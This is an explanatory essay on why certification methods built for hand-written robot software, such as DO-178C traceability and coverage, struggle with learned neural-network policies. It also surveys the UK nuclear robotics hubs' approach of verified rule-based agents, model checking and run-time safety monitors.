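# Why the certification community for autonomous robots struggled to handle learned policies

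## How certification worked, and what changed when behaviour was learned

An autonomous robot is certified when an independent body finds that it meets the rules that apply to it. Drones, driverless vehicles, warehouse carriers and care robots act without a person controlling each move and can hurt people when they fail, so regulators and assessors look for evidence of safety before these machines are used around people. For decades that evidence depended on people having written the software. An engineer could trace the line of code that made a machine slow down to the requirement that called for it.

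In the late 2010s developers began to train more of robots' behaviour. They adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs matched a body of examples or earned a high reward, and nobody wrote down the rules that resulted. A trained model that chooses a robot's actions is called a learned policy. The verification researchers, standards committees and regulators who judge robots had methods suited to behaviour that programmers had written, and they had to work out which of those methods still proved anything about learned policies.

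### From law to line of code

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define regulations as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out to ensure safe design and operation. They define certification as an independent body determining that a system conforms to those regulations, and class it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Standards, usually written by a panel of experts, give guidance on how to prove compliance. A vast number of standards exist, many of which no regulator ever uses.

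Aviation has the best-documented version of this arrangement. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, reduces the European rules for aircraft systems to one requirement, that a system should safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. This requirement does not mention code, and the detail comes from DO-178C, a software standard that the US industry body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C.

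Each regulator ties the standard to the law through a short notice. The notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA still lists as active. The circular presents DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, "but not the only means", and states that the circular itself is neither mandatory nor a regulation. A company that uses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), under which a company may propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product.

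So no law obliged anyone to apply DO-178C to a neural network. Vidot and colleagues expect no change to the regulations as long as training happens before the system enters service; they see the gap in the standards used to meet those regulations. In practice, though, a company that didn't follow the usual standards had few alternatives. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe one that the FAA proposed, the Overarching Properties. It requires a company to show only three things: that the defined behaviour is the desired behaviour, that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues noted that it lacked a clear checklist, which made it hard to enforce, and that few seemed to have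 adopted it.

DO-178C provides development assurance, meaning confidence that comes from a disciplined and documented way of building and checking software. It does not measure how safe a program is. The standard lists objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The number of objectives that apply depends on the assurance level, which engineers assign according to how bad a failure of the function would be, from level A (a failure could be catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Verification alone accounts for 43 objectives, and only a small part of them apply at level D.

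### One behaviour, as a written rule

Consider, as an example, a warehouse robot that must slow down when a person is near. DO-178C was written for aviation, but the general industrial standard IEC 61508 and its automotive descendant ISO 26262 follow the same basic pattern of setting criteria for each risk grade, and DO-178C spells out every link in that pattern. The figures below are invented.

The chain begins with a high-level requirement that the robot shall travel no faster than 0.25 metres per second when a person is within two metres. A designer turns this into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. One might say that the software shall set the speed limit to 0.25 metres per second if the scanner detects a person and the nearest object is closer than two metres, or if the scanner reports a fault. The designer added the fault condition, which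 is not in the high-level requirement, so it is a derived requirement. DO-178C requires the developer to send derived requirements to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, in case the additions create new hazards.

A programmer writes perhaps a dozen lines of source code from this, and a compiler turns them into the executable that runs on the robot. The developer records the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace from the requirements down to the code to confirm that the programmer left nothing out, and back up to confirm that a requirement called for each line.

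Testers work from the requirements and not from the code. They place a person at 1.9 metres and at 2.1 metres, and then try abnormal inputs such as a negative distance or a scanner that drops out halfway. After that come two coverage measurements. One checks that every requirement has a test. The other, structural coverage, records which parts of the code those tests exercised, and its strictness rises with the assurance level. At level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The slow-down rule has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

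| Test | Person detected | Object closer than 2 m | Scanner fault | Robot slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the scanner has detected a person, tests 1 and 3 only in the distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in the fault. The outcome changes within each pair.

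Structural coverage is useful when it comes out below 100%, because the lines that never ran can reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer had left in a branch that lifts the speed limit when the battery runs low, so that the robot gets back to its charger in time. No requirement mentions the branch, so tests based on the requirements won't reach it. The coverage report will show that those lines never ran, and somebody will have to explain them.

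### The same behaviour, as a neural network

Now suppose a network takes the camera image and outputs a speed. The developers might train it by supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the right answer. They would record skilled operators driving the robot around people and adjust the network until its speeds match theirs. Or they might use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things out in simulation, earns a reward for each delivery and loses some for passing too fast near a person. In that case, no one specifies the right speed for any given moment. According to Tambon and colleagues, programmers build ordinary software deductively, by writing down the rules that govern it, whereas training produces the rules inductively from data.

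The high-level requirement still applies when behaviour is learned. Two metres and 0.25 metres per second mean what they meant before, and testers can still stage the encounter. But the detailed requirements beneath it are gone. Engineers used to write them as "shall" statements, whereas intent now "emerges implicitly from training", as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer put it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway. Nobody can specify in text, or even in a model, every way a runway can look across weather, light and sensor quirks, so developers gather a very large number of images and count on them to complete the requirement. Images of people serve the same purpose for a robot in a warehouse. If none of them shows someone kneeling behind a pallet, the robot may ignore kneeling people even though nobody decided that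 it should, and no document contains a sentence where a reviewer could catch the mistake. The effort has to move to describing the operational domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and showing that the data represent it.

The trace from requirement to code fails next. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and none of them is the two-metre threshold. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, regard it as practically impossible to map such values to particular functions, and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. Reviewers can no longer identify derived requirements either. For example, a network might learn to treat a high-visibility vest as the sign of a person because everyone in the recordings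 wore one. The safety team could have examined that rule as a design choice in the written program, but in the network no one chose it and a reviewer cannot read it from the weights.

Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a network's weights as a parameter data item, the DO-178C category for configuration tables and databases that sit outside the code. Avionics software has long read such files, and a file of weights looks much like one. They dropped the idea because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is a reasonable demand for a short table, but for a large network it brings back the original problem.

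Structural coverage fails less visibly, because a network can reach full coverage without being tested thoroughly. The code of a network is a short loop: multiply the inputs by weights, add up the products, pass the sum through a simple function, and go on to the next layer. An image of an empty aisle runs through the same lines as an image of a crowd. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment by Pei and others in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code. The stray battery branch occupied lines of the written program that the tests had missed, but an equivalent quirk in a network would lie in some pattern among weights that every test already uses. A developer could therefore submit a perfect coverage report and have learned nothing from it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem when it warns that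 existing standards may not serve the actual intent of certification, even where a developer can apply them.

Learned policies are hard to certify because an assessor cannot say why a trained network produced a particular speed for an image, or what speed it would produce for an image that nobody has tried. People often wrongly blame randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which describes the working group on artificial intelligence, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly object that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function, so an assessor can run it a thousand times on the same image and get the same speed.

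Much of DO-178C still applies when behaviour is learned. Dmitriev and colleagues went through its objectives one at a time and judged that a developer could meet those for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority at any level, because they do not depend on the technology. At level D, they found that a developer could meet every applicable objective. In their approach, the network is trained as part of system design and given to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C applies no objectives to low-level requirements at level D, so the problems of tracing and coverage do not arise there.

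That result is sound but was fairly easy to obtain, because DO-178C hardly looks inside level D software, whoever or whatever produced it. Under the FAA circular, the source code is not part of the approved design at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network that reads airport signs, took the same kind of audit one step up, to level C, where the difficulties returned. It found no practical way to identify derived requirements and no relevant measure of how well tests cover the low-level requirements, and statement coverage was not representative. For some of these problems, the study notes that EASA's newer guidance for machine learning has no corresponding objective, which helps an applicant under that guidance but does not supply the missing evidence. A robot that can break someone's arm would rank above level D on any comparable scale.

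### Hazards on a list

The trace chain covers software, but safety engineers also rely on an older, broader assumption about the world the software operates in. As Fisher and colleagues state it, the set of potential hazards and failures is finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the set does not change over the life of the system. Where this holds, engineers can list the hazards and failures and give each one a mitigation and a check that the mitigation works. For the warehouse robot, the list might include a person stepping out from behind a rack, a blinded scanner and a worn brake.

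Even a robot that follows only written rules will meet situations that no one listed once it leaves its fenced cell for a street or a home. Automotive engineers had already recognised a related problem, which is that hazards can arise when nothing has broken. Tambon and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 21448, a specification on the "safety of the intended functionality", as a response to this problem, since a system can work exactly as its makers trained it to and still not as they intended. They add that the specification offers no strict criteria for weaknesses peculiar to learned models, such as failures on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

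Learning makes engineers unsure of the robot as well as its environment. They can read a written program to find out how the robot will respond, but they cannot read a trained network this way. Fisher and colleagues worry most about components that learn in service, because these may acquire behaviours that did not exist when the list was drawn up. A frozen model, which no longer changes in service, is a milder case. Its behaviours are partly unknown but stay the same, so an investigator who finds a fault in March can still study it in June. Fisher and colleagues also warn that regulators will stifle the use of autonomous systems in all but the most static environments if they keep to the three assumptions.

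### What the industry committee concluded

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation, with members from industry, the authorities and universities. The committee says it published its first document, a statement of concerns, on 30 April 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* page describes the document as a gap analysis that reviews the standards for aircraft and ground systems, software and hardware, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning project, and outlines what a new standard would need.

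SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, later summarised the gap. Conventional certification relies on engineering from explicit knowledge, designs that people make for others to read and audit, and source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements. In a machine-learning project, data drive the engineering, people cannot directly understand the model's complex design, and a machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own to give adequate confidence in machine learning for use in aviation, as an earlier study by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute also found.

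The words "on its own" matter in that finding, because the committee proposed to keep the existing standards. Its slides leave the system-level process and the conventional software and hardware standards in place and add a new document for the learned part only. The statement records a consensus among specialists, not an experimental result. SAE International gives as its rationale the need to understand how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used", so the committee started from the premise that a gap existed. Dmitriev and colleagues complained that the statement did not discuss specific objectives in detail. Their own audit did, and it showed that the gap closes at level D. Still, the two accounts agree on where the old chain fails, and nobody has since shown that it works for a learned model at the higher levels. The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine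 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still calls for significant advances in both assurance frameworks and certification processes. The standard meant to follow the statement of concerns was still a draft in late October 2026, with EUROCAE aiming to publish it at the end of the year.

### Perception, policy and continued learning

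"Machine learning in a robot" covers three situations that make very different demands on an assessor, and much confusion comes from applying a result for one to another.

In learned perception or advice, the model recognises or recommends something, and a written rule or a person decides what to do. A warehouse robot would use a network to report "person, 1.8 metres" and leave the speed to the dozen lines of code from before. The rule keeps its requirement, its trace and its four tests. The network's report has none of these, and a rule for slowing near people does nothing if the network fails to detect the person. Aviation has gone furthest with this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, a compact neural network that suggests altitudes to a pilot. It replaced a slower conventional algorithm,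 which presumably gave the engineers a reference answer to compare it with. Collins chose it as a trial because the stakes were low. The pilot makes the decision, the function is at level D, and the FAA agreed with the company on a means of compliance.

A frozen learned policy sets the robot's speed itself, with no written rule between its output and the wheels. It is also harder to test than a recognition network, which an assessor can run on labelled images that weren't used in training and count the errors. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so a robot that brakes late ends up closer to the person, in a position that may not appear in the recordings. If the developers used reinforcement learning, they didn't start with a set of correct answers either. Tambon and colleagues point out that such training has no fixed dataset, because the data come from the model's interaction with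 its environment. An assessor who wants to inspect the data in place of the missing requirements therefore has much less to inspect.

The aviation literature mostly does not cover this case. Vidot and colleagues' survey and Dmitriev and colleagues' audit are both limited to supervised learning before deployment. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only non-adaptive supervised models, up to level C. A supervised policy could in principle fit within those limits, but many robot developers train their policies with reinforcement learning, for which EUROCAE lists only a gap analysis, due in mid-2027.

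The last situation is a system that keeps learning in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, and directs the first approvals to the learned kind. It does so because an authority approves a particular version of a product. Under the FAA circular, anyone who modifies approved software must carry out a change impact analysis, which means identifying the change, working out its effects, deciding what to verify again and then verifying it. A robot that updated its weights every night would need a new analysis after each update, and since no one can trace the weights to functions, no one could say which earlier checks were out of date.

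People often conflate reinforcement learning with continued learning. Dmitriev and colleagues name reinforcement learning as an example of the adaptive techniques they exclude, and it can be adaptive. But a developer can also train a policy by reinforcement in a simulator, freeze it, and ship the same weights in every robot. Such a policy still raises all the difficulties of missing intent and missing trace, but not those caused by a product changing after approval.

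## Keep the robot's decisions in readable rules: the answer of the verification hubs

If a warehouse robot's neural network only outputs "person, 1.8 metres", the decision to slow down is made in separate code that a reviewer can read. In the late 2010s, a group of British computer scientists based an approach to certification on this separation. They expected robots to learn to see, and perhaps to move, but they wanted robots to choose their next action using a program that people could read and whose properties a computer could prove.

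### The hubs and their verification group

The group's money came from a government programme for robots in places dangerous to people. The official evaluation, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), puts the public investment at about £112.4 million and the matching funds, mainly from businesses, at about £87.4 million. The programme started with four research hubs and 78 innovation projects. Two of the hubs, Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) and the National Centre for Nuclear Robotics (NCNR), worked on robots for nuclear sites. ORCA worked on robots for offshore energy installations, and FAIR-SPACE on robots for space.

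The hubs' main task was to develop robots and move them closer to use, in the hope that machines would take over work such as dismantling old nuclear plants and inspecting offshore structures. Certification mattered because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks the safety of any system on a British nuclear site, so a robot that nobody could show to be safe would stay in the laboratory. RAIN worked on this directly with the regulator. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Luckcuck, who had been colleagues at the University of Liverpool, led the verification work, and ORCA funded related research by the same three. The evaluation's case studies of the other hubs instead cover NCNR's robotic cutting and sorting of radioactive material and FAIR-SPACE's work with the Shadow Robot Company. Dennis had helped to build a tool for proving properties of decision-making programs, so the group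 already had a method to apply.

### Proving what a robot will choose, and why

A driverless car might break the speed limit because it held a false belief about the limit, or because it calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues use these two cases to argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. The speed record could look the same in both cases, but the first car needs a better map, while the second may need no repair.

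To get at the reasons for a robot's decisions, the group wanted robots to contain a rational agent, a program that stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit items. An agent for an inspection rover might hold the belief that radiation is high, the goal of photographing every waste container and the intention of driving to the third one. The agent acts through rules, each with a guard that lists the conditions its beliefs must meet before it may act. An investigator who wants to know why the rover turned round can look up which rule fired and which beliefs triggered it.

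Guards matter because the safety of most actions depends on the situation. Luckcuck, in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, compares the robot to a person learning to drive, who must learn to choose each action only when it is safe, since almost every available action could be unsafe at the wrong moment. Writing that skill as guarded rules lets an assessor inspect it and restores much of the traceability lost with a neural network. A reviewer can trace a guard to the requirement that called for it and spot a rule that nobody asked for.

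The strongest argument for this approach concerns the limits of proof. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues conceded that nobody can model the real world accurately in a finite way, so engineers cannot exhaustively check everything that might happen to a robot. Checking an agent's choices is a much smaller task. Engineers cannot prove that a rover will never enter high radiation, because its sensor may fail, but they can prove that it will never choose to drive on while it believes that radiation is high. Tests cannot establish even that much, because each one shows only what the robot did on one of a vast range of possible occasions.

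Society licenses people on roughly these terms. A driving examiner checks whether the driver makes sound decisions based on what they could see, and doesn't require a guarantee that they will never collide with anything.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control in a tight loop with the environment, as an autopilot does. The rules layer holds explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer deals with situations the rules did not anticipate, or in which following a rule would do harm, as airmanship does in aviation.

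When a drone is about to crash, the reactions layer keeps it as steady as possible. A rule forbids the drone from crossing the virtual fence around an unpopulated area. If obeying that rule means coming down on a town, the principles layer should break the rule, warn air traffic control and bring the drone down where nobody lives. A robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs a principles layer, because a rule that switches it off covers nearly everything that can go wrong.

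The division lets engineers match the method of proof to the kind of decision. Rules suit formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. Engineers have verified communication protocols and air traffic control systems this way. Reactions are harder to verify because they involve continuous motion, and the proofs soon depend on coarse simplifications or specialised numerical methods. For principles, researchers have verified the ethical choices of some agents, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing that layer. They also acknowledged that regulators were unlikely at the time to certify the systems in their case studies.

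A learned policy for driving or grasping fits most naturally among the reactions, where proof is weakest. The framework therefore relies on the layers above to prevent unsafe behavior.

### A model check on an inspection robot

The group's main tool was model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program to check whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the computer returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that breaks it.

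*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes an agent that makes the high-level decisions for a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store. The agent can hold two beliefs about radiation at its current location, danger_red and danger_orange, and the entrance to the store is also the decontamination zone. The two rules below are an invented and much smaller version of that agent. On each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from the radiation sensor and applies whichever rule's guard is satisfied.

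- Inspect: if the agent believes neither danger_red nor danger_orange, and is not already heading for the entrance, go on to the next inspection point.
- Leave: if the agent believes danger_red, head for the entrance.

The engineers want two properties. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and with "danger" standing for either belief, they are:

- No advance: □ (B danger → ¬ go_on)
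- Retreat: □ (B danger → ◇ go_home)

The square means "at every step", B means "the agent believes", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and the diamond means "now or at some later step". Under "no advance", the agent must never choose a new inspection point while it believes there is danger. Under "retreat", whenever the agent believes there is danger, it must eventually head for the entrance.

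The checker starts with the rover at the entrance and no radiation. The Inspect rule fires and the rover drives to the first point. Nothing in the program determines what the sensor will report there, so the checker tries all four combinations of beliefs:

| Believes danger_red | Believes danger_orange | Choice under the draft rules | Choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | next inspection point | next inspection point |
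| yes | no | entrance | entrance |
| no | yes | none: no guard is satisfied | entrance |
| yes | yes | entrance | entrance |

The search branches again from each of these. Four combinations of beliefs and two courses of action (inspecting or heading home) give only eight situations, so the search soon runs out of new ones.

The draft rules satisfy the No advance property but not Retreat. In the counterexample, the rover reaches the first point and the sensor keeps reporting orange. Neither rule applies, so the rover stays in the radiation forever. Once the programmer adds danger_orange to the guard of the Leave rule, both properties hold in every run, including runs that no tester would have thought to stage.

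The draft passed the "No advance" check because a rover that stands still never advances. Fisher and colleagues warn of the same problem in air traffic control, where a system could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much traffic a system must handle as well as what it must avoid.

For real agents, the group used Agent Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs the agent's own code through all its possible behaviours. Many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, and someone then has to show that the description is accurate. Checking the code itself removes that step but can be slow.

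The proof starts from what the agent believes, however good the tool. If the radiation sensor fails and always reports zero, the agent never believes there is danger, and the rover drives on without breaking either property. Evidence about the sensor and the motors has to come from elsewhere. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) combined model checking with simulation and experiments on a real robot, so that each could make up for gaps in the others. The hubs later recommended this combination.

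### Requirements from human licences, and limits that the robot checks

A model checker needs properties to check, and rules written for people leave many of them out. Fisher and colleagues propose to recover them from how people qualify for the same job. Engineers would list what a licence tests, what it takes for granted, which laws apply and when someone may justifiably break them, and what the controls assume about their user. The abilities that a licence takes for granted are the most troublesome. No regulation tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one were missing, but engineers have to build that check into software. Examiners also cannot simply reuse the tests. A written exam shows something about a person, who has to reason out many of the answers, but very little about software that can memorise them all.

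The proposal allows for systems whose reasoning nobody can read. If software reasons explicitly about ethical priorities, assessors verify its rules. Otherwise, as would be the case for a learned policy, they test its behaviour in scenarios designed for that purpose. This is workable, but it checks a sample of runs instead of proving something about every run, and there is no obvious end to the list of things people take for granted that the scenarios would need to cover.

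A certificate also depends on conditions that may change after the robot enters service. In 2018, Fisher and colleagues proposed self-certification, in which the robot checks whether it is still operating within the limits under which an independent body approved it. The name is slightly misleading, because the robot does not renew its own approval. For this check, the agent uses a safety model, drawn from the assumptions in the original safety assessment, and a self model, which describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, then ignore it, change the mission or alert an operator. The fault is harder to detect if the sensor reports on time but sends wrong data.

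Self-certification fits learned policies poorly. The self model needs a description, ideally a formal one, of each component's expected behaviour, and no one has written one for a learned policy. Engineers can describe limits on the policy's output, such as a top speed, but that is much less than a description of what it should do.

### Four robots and a stand-off

The group took these ideas to the nuclear industry early. *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, 2022) dates the first workshop with the ONR to September 2018. At the next workshop, in Manchester on 12 April 2019, nuclear operators, suppliers, academics and six people from the regulator discussed four systems in use or under development.

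| Organisation | Task | What the system did by itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | Maintenance inside a fusion reactor, with arms that copy an operator's movements | Returned to a "home" position |
| National Nuclear Laboratory | Laser cutting of radioactive material | Planned the cut between two points that the operator chose |
| Sellafield Ltd | Laser cutting of contaminated waste into smaller pieces | Planned the cuts from a scan and carried them out |
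| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Handling radioactive material in a sealed box | Nothing: an operator controlled the arm remotely |

Luckcuck's report mentions no learned policy in any of them, and the protection it describes was largely physical. The National Nuclear Laboratory's laser could fire only when it pointed at a reinforced plate. At Sellafield, a "fuse curtain" cut the power if the laser strayed outside the safe area.

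The participants then imagined the same machines with more autonomy. Their discussion showed that most operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. Many in the industry also believed that operators did not want autonomy and that the ONR would not readily permit it. Luckcuck judged that this situation had stalled even semi-autonomous systems until very recently.

This is one organiser's account, and the organiser's group had an interest in persuading people to trust verified software. But the distrust it describes covered software of every kind. Nuclear operators already objected to ordinary code before they applied the same objection to learned models, so neural networks cannot have been the original cause of the delay in this industry. According to *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020), the regulator, the ONR, had published no guidance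 specific to autonomous systems, and both workshops showed that the industry had no standard good practice for building robots that could be robustly verified.

### What the white paper says about learning

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), RAIN's joint guidance with the regulator, has three authors from the ONR alongside Luckcuck, Dennis and Fisher. It is a non-binding white paper meant to supplement existing standards and provide a basis for discussion.

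The white paper recommends building robots so that people can verify them. It advises developers to choose between an agent and a neural network much as they would choose a programming language for a safety-critical system, with ease of verification as a key factor. According to the white paper, agents will probably be easier to verify formally. It recommends using opaque techniques such as data-driven machine learning only where necessary, and avoiding learning in service unless it is absolutely necessary.

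Where developers do use a learned component, RAIN wants a "governor", a component that is easier to analyse, placed between it and the rest of the robot. The governor should check a classifier's output before that output can drive the motors. Developers should also define in advance what the learned component must never do, and enforce this with a run-time monitor. This is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and takes over or stops the robot when a limit is near. The monitor may need its own hardware, so that one fault cannot disable both. For neural networks, RAIN's white paper also calls for an analysis of the worst-case rate of misclassification and of whether small changes in an image change the answer. Other researchers were trying to settle the second question with proofs about the networks themselves.

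The white paper's other recommendations are cautious. New autonomous robots should start behind existing physical barriers and keep remote control as a backup, and a version that only advises an operator can serve as a prototype. The white paper makes a good case for simulation, citing a study by Sotiropoulos and others in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test.

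In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) made a sharper distinction. They wrote that strong mathematical analysis might be impossible for low-level decisions, such as classifying an image, but that developers and regulators should treat it as essential for high-level choices about what the robot does. This rule is clear for a robot that separates the two kinds of decision. It helps much less with a frozen policy that turns camera images directly into movement, because there the low-level decisions largely determine what the robot does.

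The principles were also abstract. A RAIN brochure on HTP Graphics' website lists step-by-step guides, generic architectures and case studies of formal methods as work still to do.

### Two ways to stop an underwater robot

A workshop at Culham on 16 March 2022 moved from principles to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. By then, RAIN had put some robots on nuclear sites, including Vega at Dounreay. The RAIN Autonomy and Verification Working Group considered Vega's safety case there relatively simple, because the only significant hazard was contamination of the robot itself. To illustrate a harder case, Chris Anderson of the University of Manchester presented one for an imaginary robot.

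Anderson and Dennis (2023) published the argument in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, drawing on comments from the ONR and Sellafield. Their robot surveys a pond that stores spent nuclear fuel under more than ten metres of water, and they examine the hazard of a collision with the pond or its contents. They propose two safety functions, which are the parts of a machine that people rely on to prevent harm.

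One device is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The device is crude and cannot steer the robot round an obstacle, but engineers can predict its behaviour and estimate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could use it straight away.

The alternative is a verified agent that takes evasive action if either a learned image classifier or an independent sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, reports an obstacle. This "one out of two" arrangement limits the damage the classifier can do. The sensor can still trigger the manoeuvre if the classifier misses an obstacle, and if the classifier reports one that isn't there, the robot dodges unnecessarily. The safety claim depends on the sensor and the agent, because Anderson and Dennis did not consider it feasible to place any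 claim on the machine-learning components.

That design was not ready, because the tools for writing and checking the agent were academic software that depended on Java, and a nuclear site would prefer a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. After several years of collaboration with the regulator, the option available for use was a switch that would have worked equally well on a robot with no intelligence. The verified agent, the hubs' own contribution, was still a medium-term prospect.

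### Slow uptake

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, which considered inspection robots for railways, nuclear sites and underwater structures. The participants discussed what evidence they would expect and whether AI should be independent of the safety system, and they found the usual methods often inadequate for systems that learn. For the nuclear example, the organisers had to assume that the robot would receive a detailed map of inspection points in advance and that radiation in the room would stay stable once it was inside. Those conditions are reasonable for a first deployment, but they remove many of the unexpected situations that make autonomy useful.

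The official evaluation, dated 2023 but posted in July 2025, found that the programme had done well at research and poorly at getting robots into service. Its collaborative and demonstrator projects advanced by an average of one step on the usual technology readiness scale, from developing a proof of concept to demonstrating it at a test site, while projects whose applications failed did not advance. User adoption remained low, which Technopolis and Ipsos MORI attribute to immature technology, small markets, a lack of skills, cautious customers and regulatory barriers. They recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which developers, users and regulators try out a system together. The ONR has since run its own AI trials. The strongest commercial success was outside extreme environments, at a company whose robots pack fruit and vegetables.

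The evaluation does not separate robots built with readable rules from the rest, so it remains unclear whether those rules helped or hindered. It does present regulation as one obstacle among several. A more recent workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), puts more weight on proof. It attributes the limited use of AI in the nuclear industry to the difficulty of showing that AI is safe for specific operations, and across several industries it finds a gap between promising verification techniques and evidence convincing enough for deployment.

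### When the network makes the decisions

The hubs' method assumes that engineers can put a robot's high-level decisions in a separate program. That was a fair assumption in 2019, when nuclear operators mostly had path planning in mind and a person or a short list of rules could decide when to begin. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nothing in such a network is labelled as a belief or a goal. A developer can still put an agent on top, but if the network plans and carries out the steps of the task, the agent has little left to decide beyond starting and stopping. Proofs about the agent remain valid, but they cover less and less of what the robot does.

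Defenders of the method can answer that how much behaviour is proved matters less than which decisions the proof covers. For example, *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that uses a vision-language-action model to handle machined parts and measure them against a specification. The model can propose actions, but it cannot directly pass a part. Deterministic software first checks that the robot has collected complete and admissible measurements for every requirement in scope. The researchers tested the system on a physical robot with four families of parts.

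Readable rules work for decisions that have a definite outcome and a written criterion, such as passing a part, opening a valve or entering a high-radiation room. They do not prevent harm caused by the movement itself. The gate in the inspection robot protects the customer from a bad part, but it doesn't stop the arm from hitting a technician's hand. No readable decision precedes that injury, so engineers have to limit the movement from outside.

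### From decision-maker to safety function

The verified agent remained in use by moving outside the control system. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) splits a robot into a control system, which does the routine work and may contain neural networks, and an independent safety system that can override it. The agent no longer plans the mission but serves as a safety function. In the prototype, its one requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

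Much of the earlier method also works for this smaller job. Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in structured English, used a tool to translate it into temporal logic, and checked the agent's code against it with Agent Java PathFinder. A separate proof covers the connection between the agent and the control system. They tested the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store and on a small four-wheeled robot in the laboratory. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the running code, as the older standards demand, and the proof stays the same if a developer replaces the controller with a learned one. Other researchers on nuclear robots had already taken a similar approach with run-time monitors. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) treats the software of a simulated inspection rover as a black box and checks only the messages that pass between its parts.

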